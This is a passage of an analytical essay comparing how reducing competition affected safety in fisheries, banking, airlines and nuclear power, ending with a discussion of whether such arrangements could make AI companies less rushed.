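| Atlantic scallops | All year | All year | About −24% |
| Red king crab | 4.5 days | 93 days | No significant change |
| Pacific whiting | 161 days | 199 days | No significant change |
| West Coast groundfish trawl | All year | All year | More than +50% |

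The new estimate for sablefish is about half the original one, but still large. The best evidence comes from the years just before 2001, when the sablefish season began with a short derby and ended with a "mop-up" period in which each boat had its own limit. The same boats fished under both systems in the same year, and they took high-wind trips at a rate about 70% lower in the mop-up periods than in the derby.

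Pfeiffer and colleagues also estimated how much extra revenue would persuade a scallop boat to sail on a windy day. The amount was about $2,300 when anyone could fish. It fell to $1,500 when managers introduced quarterly limits for the whole fleet, which gave boats a reason to race, and rose to $6,000 under individual quotas.

Before quotas, the groundfish boats had never raced. Each was allowed a certain catch every two months, which spread its trips over the year. Under quotas, owners packed those trips into less time to join other fisheries, some of which still had a race. King crab crews likewise hurried to finish before the snow crab season. So a rule that ends a race in one market can still leave people hurrying because of another market.

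The king crab fleet shrank from 243 boats to 70. Newcomers to a quota fishery have to buy or rent the right to fish from people who already hold it. The effect on crews may be milder than critics feared. *The distributional outcomes of rights-based management in fisheries* reports that average daily pay fell slightly after quotas began and that pay became less unequal. It also reports that the higher cost of renting quota reduced owners' returns but hardly affected crews.

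### Banks with something to lose

In 1933, after thousands of American banks had failed, Congress banned interest on ordinary checking accounts and let regulators cap the interest on savings. Supporters of these limits thought banks that could not outbid one another for deposits would have less need to make risky loans. Banks still competed for borrowers, and they attracted savers with more branches, better service and gifts. Congress phased out the caps on savings interest between 1980 and 1986.

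Deposit insurance, which the government had also introduced in the 1930s, gave banks a reason to gamble from the start. Insured savers have little reason to care what their bank does with their money, and the insurer charged careful and reckless banks the same rate. Yet the insurance caused few serious problems until the 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), the economist Michael Keeley proposed that protection from competition had held banks back. Safe profits made a licence to run a bank valuable (economists call this its charter value), and a bank that failed would lose it.

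In an invented example, a bank can earn a safe 4 or take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 30 or losing 60. The gamble loses 15 on average. But the shareholders have put in only 10, so if the gamble fails, they lose that 10 and the charter, and the insurer pays the other 50.

| Charter value | Shareholders' average result from gambling | Result from playing safe |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 30 = 0 | 4 |
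| 5 | 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | 4 |

When the charter is worth 20, the shareholders prefer safety. If competition cuts its value to 5, they prefer the gamble, although it is just as wasteful as before.

Keeley's working paper, *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (1988), used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He measured charter value by the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their book value. This ratio fell as competition grew, and banks with lower ratios had a higher risk of default. The pattern fits his argument, but causation could partly run the other way, since investors also mark down a bank whose loans have already gone bad.

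The savings and loan associations, lenders that specialised in mortgages and failed in large numbers in the 1980s, present a more specific challenge. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes their failure to interest rates. These lenders had made long-term mortgages at fixed rates with money that savers could withdraw at short notice. A lender that earned 6% on its mortgages and had to pay 9% for deposits would lose money however little competition it faced. Government rules had pushed the lenders into this position, and officials then let hundreds of insolvent ones stay open, which left them able to gamble with insured deposits. Keeley's argument explains why an almost worthless lender would gamble, but in this account the lenders lost their value because of interest rates and government rules, not competition.

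Later research on charter value and risk is mixed. *Bank Regulation and Risk Taking Incentives* points out that restrictions can make banks riskier by keeping them from diversifying their investments. In support of Keeley, *Bank Risk Taking* finds that banks with more power over their depositors take less credit risk. A one-standard-deviation increase in that power is associated with a 7.2% lower ratio of risk-weighted assets to core capital. The difference is modest, and the finding does not show that interest ceilings would be a good way to produce it.

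When market interest rates rose far above the ceilings in the 1970s, savers moved their money to non-bank funds that could pay more. The ceilings still stopped banks from outbidding each other, but they could not protect the banks' profits from these funds. Savers who stayed with banks paid for the policy in lost interest. With a ceiling of 5% and a market rate of 10%, someone with $10,000 in the bank gave up $500 a year in interest.

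### Air travel after deregulation

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what fares they could charge. Unable to cut prices, airlines competed on service. Congress then lifted these controls, and many people expected safety to suffer. In *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, McKenzie quotes the lawyer Paul Dempsey, who complained that intense price competition had had "a deleterious effect upon carrier safety".

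Accident records do not support him. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of the research, reports that accidents per million flights were 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. If airlines had been skimping on maintenance, accidents that began with equipment failure should have become more common. In one set of records they fell by 71%, more than accidents overall.

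Deregulation probably did not cause the improvement. After 1978 the accident rate roughly continued its trend since 1955, and between 1987 and 1990 it was slightly worse than that trend. The evidence on new airlines is mixed. In one study, their fatality risk was 1 in 870,000 flights, compared with 1 in 11.8 million for established airlines, but only 3 of the 19 newcomers had a fatal accident, and each of those had just one. Most studies that counted all accidents found newcomers no more dangerous than established airlines.

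Cheaper flights may even have saved lives by leading people to fly instead of drive. One study estimated that they cut car travel by nearly 4%. Rose considered this implausibly large, but calculated that even a fifth of the effect would save more than 300 lives a year, which is more than the number of airline passengers who had died in any of the previous ten years.

Yet financial pressure seems to have made some airlines less safe. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose followed 35 airlines between 1957 and 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue). Because the margin came from the year before, the cost of an accident could not explain the low profits. She also adjusted for flight length, experience, foreign routes and conditions in Alaska. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher went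 with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, so the link is unlikely to exist simply because well-managed airlines were both more profitable and safer. The link seemed strongest among smaller airlines, while the largest showed no clear effect. She suggested that large airlines might find it easier to raise money or that inspectors might watch them more closely.

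The two findings are compatible because profits have only a small effect on accidents. By Rose's figures, competition that cut margins by five percentage points would raise accidents by about 5% and fatal accidents by more than 15%. Better aircraft and other improvements were reducing accidents much faster than that. Congress had also left the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety regulator, in place when it ended the CAB's control of fares. The FAA tightened its rules for small commuter airlines in 1978, and the death rate among their passengers then fell by more than half.

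A later BYU study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. This complicates the idea that poor airlines are the dangerous ones. Managers may be most tempted to trim safety spending when a small saving would let them hit a target. If so, regulators should watch companies just short of their targets as well as those in trouble.

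### Nuclear plants that inspected one another

Within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American electricity companies decided that they needed help from one another, and that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) transcript, their representatives later told the commission that they had "equated safety with compliance with regulation".

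INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced people from other companies. The team watches the plant operate and compares it with standards the industry helps to write, although INPO makes the final decision. Slides by its then president, the retired admiral James Ellis, list numerical grades and "tough language" among its methods. The reports are confidential. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, if a plant does badly, INPO can go to the company's board and press for new leaders or a shutdown. When some members challenged INPO during its first five years, the industry gave it more authority.

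Chief executives take part in INPO themselves. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the head of an electricity company that owned a nuclear plant called their involvement "the key to the success of INPO". A manager can dismiss a regulator's form more easily than a bad grade that other executives know about.

INPO's grades affect what a plant pays for insurance and how much it can get. Devanney, a critic of the NRC who writes about nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress changed in 1975 so that every reactor owner would have to contribute to the compensation after a serious accident, making the companies one another's insurers.

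Shared insurance can encourage carelessness unless inspections come with it. Suppose ten companies split the cost of any accident equally, and one causes $1 billion in damage. It pays only $100 million, so it has less reason to be careful than if it paid the full amount. The other nine pay $900 million between them, which gives them a strong reason to inspect it beforehand.

Devanney calls the arrangement a "suicide pact", but this exaggerates the role of insurance, since each owner's contribution was at first limited to $5 million per reactor. Another accident could do far more damage by turning the public and politicians against every plant. According to an INPO document published by the NRC, the companies recognised that "all nuclear utilities are affected by the action of any one utility". The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a history based on more than a hundred interviews,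 describes the same predicament.

A year after the Three Mile Island accident, American reactors were running about 60% of the time. By 2010 they had been above 90% for three years. This is encouraging, because a well-run plant has fewer unplanned shutdowns, but it measures reliability rather than the chance of a meltdown. Rees credits INPO with a large part in the improvement. Nobody can say how large, because regulators also demanded changes after the accident and there was no similar group of plants without INPO to compare against.

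These companies were hardly rivals in the ordinary sense. Most had a monopoly on selling electricity in their own area, so they lost no customers by admitting a mistake or lending their best engineers to another plant. Oil companies compete more directly. In August 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill, the co-chair of the presidential commission on the spill told Reuters that drilling needed a similar body "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). The commission later recommended one (NEI Nuclear Notes, *BP Spill Commission Recommends Self-Regulator for Oil Industry Based on Nuclear Model*, 2011).

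### The cases compared

| Case | Rivalry removed | Rivalry left | Safety result | Cost | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing quotas | Catching fish before others could | Costs, quality, and buying quota | Fewer high-wind trips in five of eight fisheries | Far fewer boats in some fleets | Fisheries managers |
| Deposit ceilings | Bidding for savings with higher interest | Branches, service and loans | Disputed | Savers earned less | Bank regulators |
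| Airline regulation | Fares and the entry of new airlines | Service | Accidents fell at a similar rate with and without it | Higher fares | The CAB for fares, the FAA for safety |
| INPO | Little, though companies could no longer run a plant badly unnoticed | Little, because most had local monopolies | More reliable plants, with an uncertain effect on accidents | The public cannot read the reports | Other plant owners and insurers, with the NRC behind them |

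The evidence is strongest for the fishing quotas, which changed the particular reward that made people hurry. Airline fare controls restricted competition much more broadly, without any clear benefit to safety. A reformer who wants AI companies to be more careful therefore has to identify what they gain by rushing, because reducing competition in general may achieve nothing.

### Would the same arrangements work for AI?

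Fishing quotas and INPO both worked where a firm could be careful without losing its business. A fish caught next month is worth about as much as one caught today, and an electricity company's customers could not switch suppliers. An AI laboratory that waits can lose its customers to a rival's newer model. Dividing a fixed total of computing power between laboratories, as fishery managers divide the allowed catch, would stop them from outspending one another, but the first to finish a new model would still win those customers.

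Common release dates would be closer to a fishing quota. If no company could release a frontier model before 1 September, a company that finished in June would gain no sales over one that finished in August, and it could use the summer for testing. Companies would still compete to have the best model on that date, and they could use their unreleased models for their own research. Common release dates would therefore remove only part of the link between speed and the prize, and that link accounts for much of the danger in Gan's race model.

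Outsiders would be harder to keep out of AI than out of fishing or nuclear power, where nobody could operate without a permit. If an American rule held back the leading laboratories for long, customers could switch to the Chinese laboratories close behind, much as savers left the banks when the interest ceilings became too low. Controls on advanced chips make it harder for outsiders to compete, but they are not a licence system.

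The enforcers in the successful cases also knew what to look for. An official can weigh a catch, and an experienced operator can recognise a badly run control room. AI inspectors would have a harder job, because experts still dispute what their tests prove. Visiting engineers from a competitor might also learn methods worth billions of dollars, so an AI version of INPO would probably need its own permanent staff. Its confidential reports could include evidence that a company would refuse to publish, but the public would have to trust the inspectors.

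AI companies share some of one another's risks, since a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all. But a smaller accident at one company might help the others by sending them its customers, which could hardly happen to nuclear plants with local monopolies. The jointly owned insurer suggested in the 2025 survey of AI experts would give the companies a direct financial reason to prevent each other's accidents. It would need the power to inspect its members and refuse to cover reckless ones. The law would also have to make insurance compulsory, which agreements between laboratories cannot do, because otherwise a company could leave.

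These arrangements take time to build. The sablefish fishery took six years to move from derbies to full quotas. INPO was operating within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, but only because the accident had frightened the whole industry.
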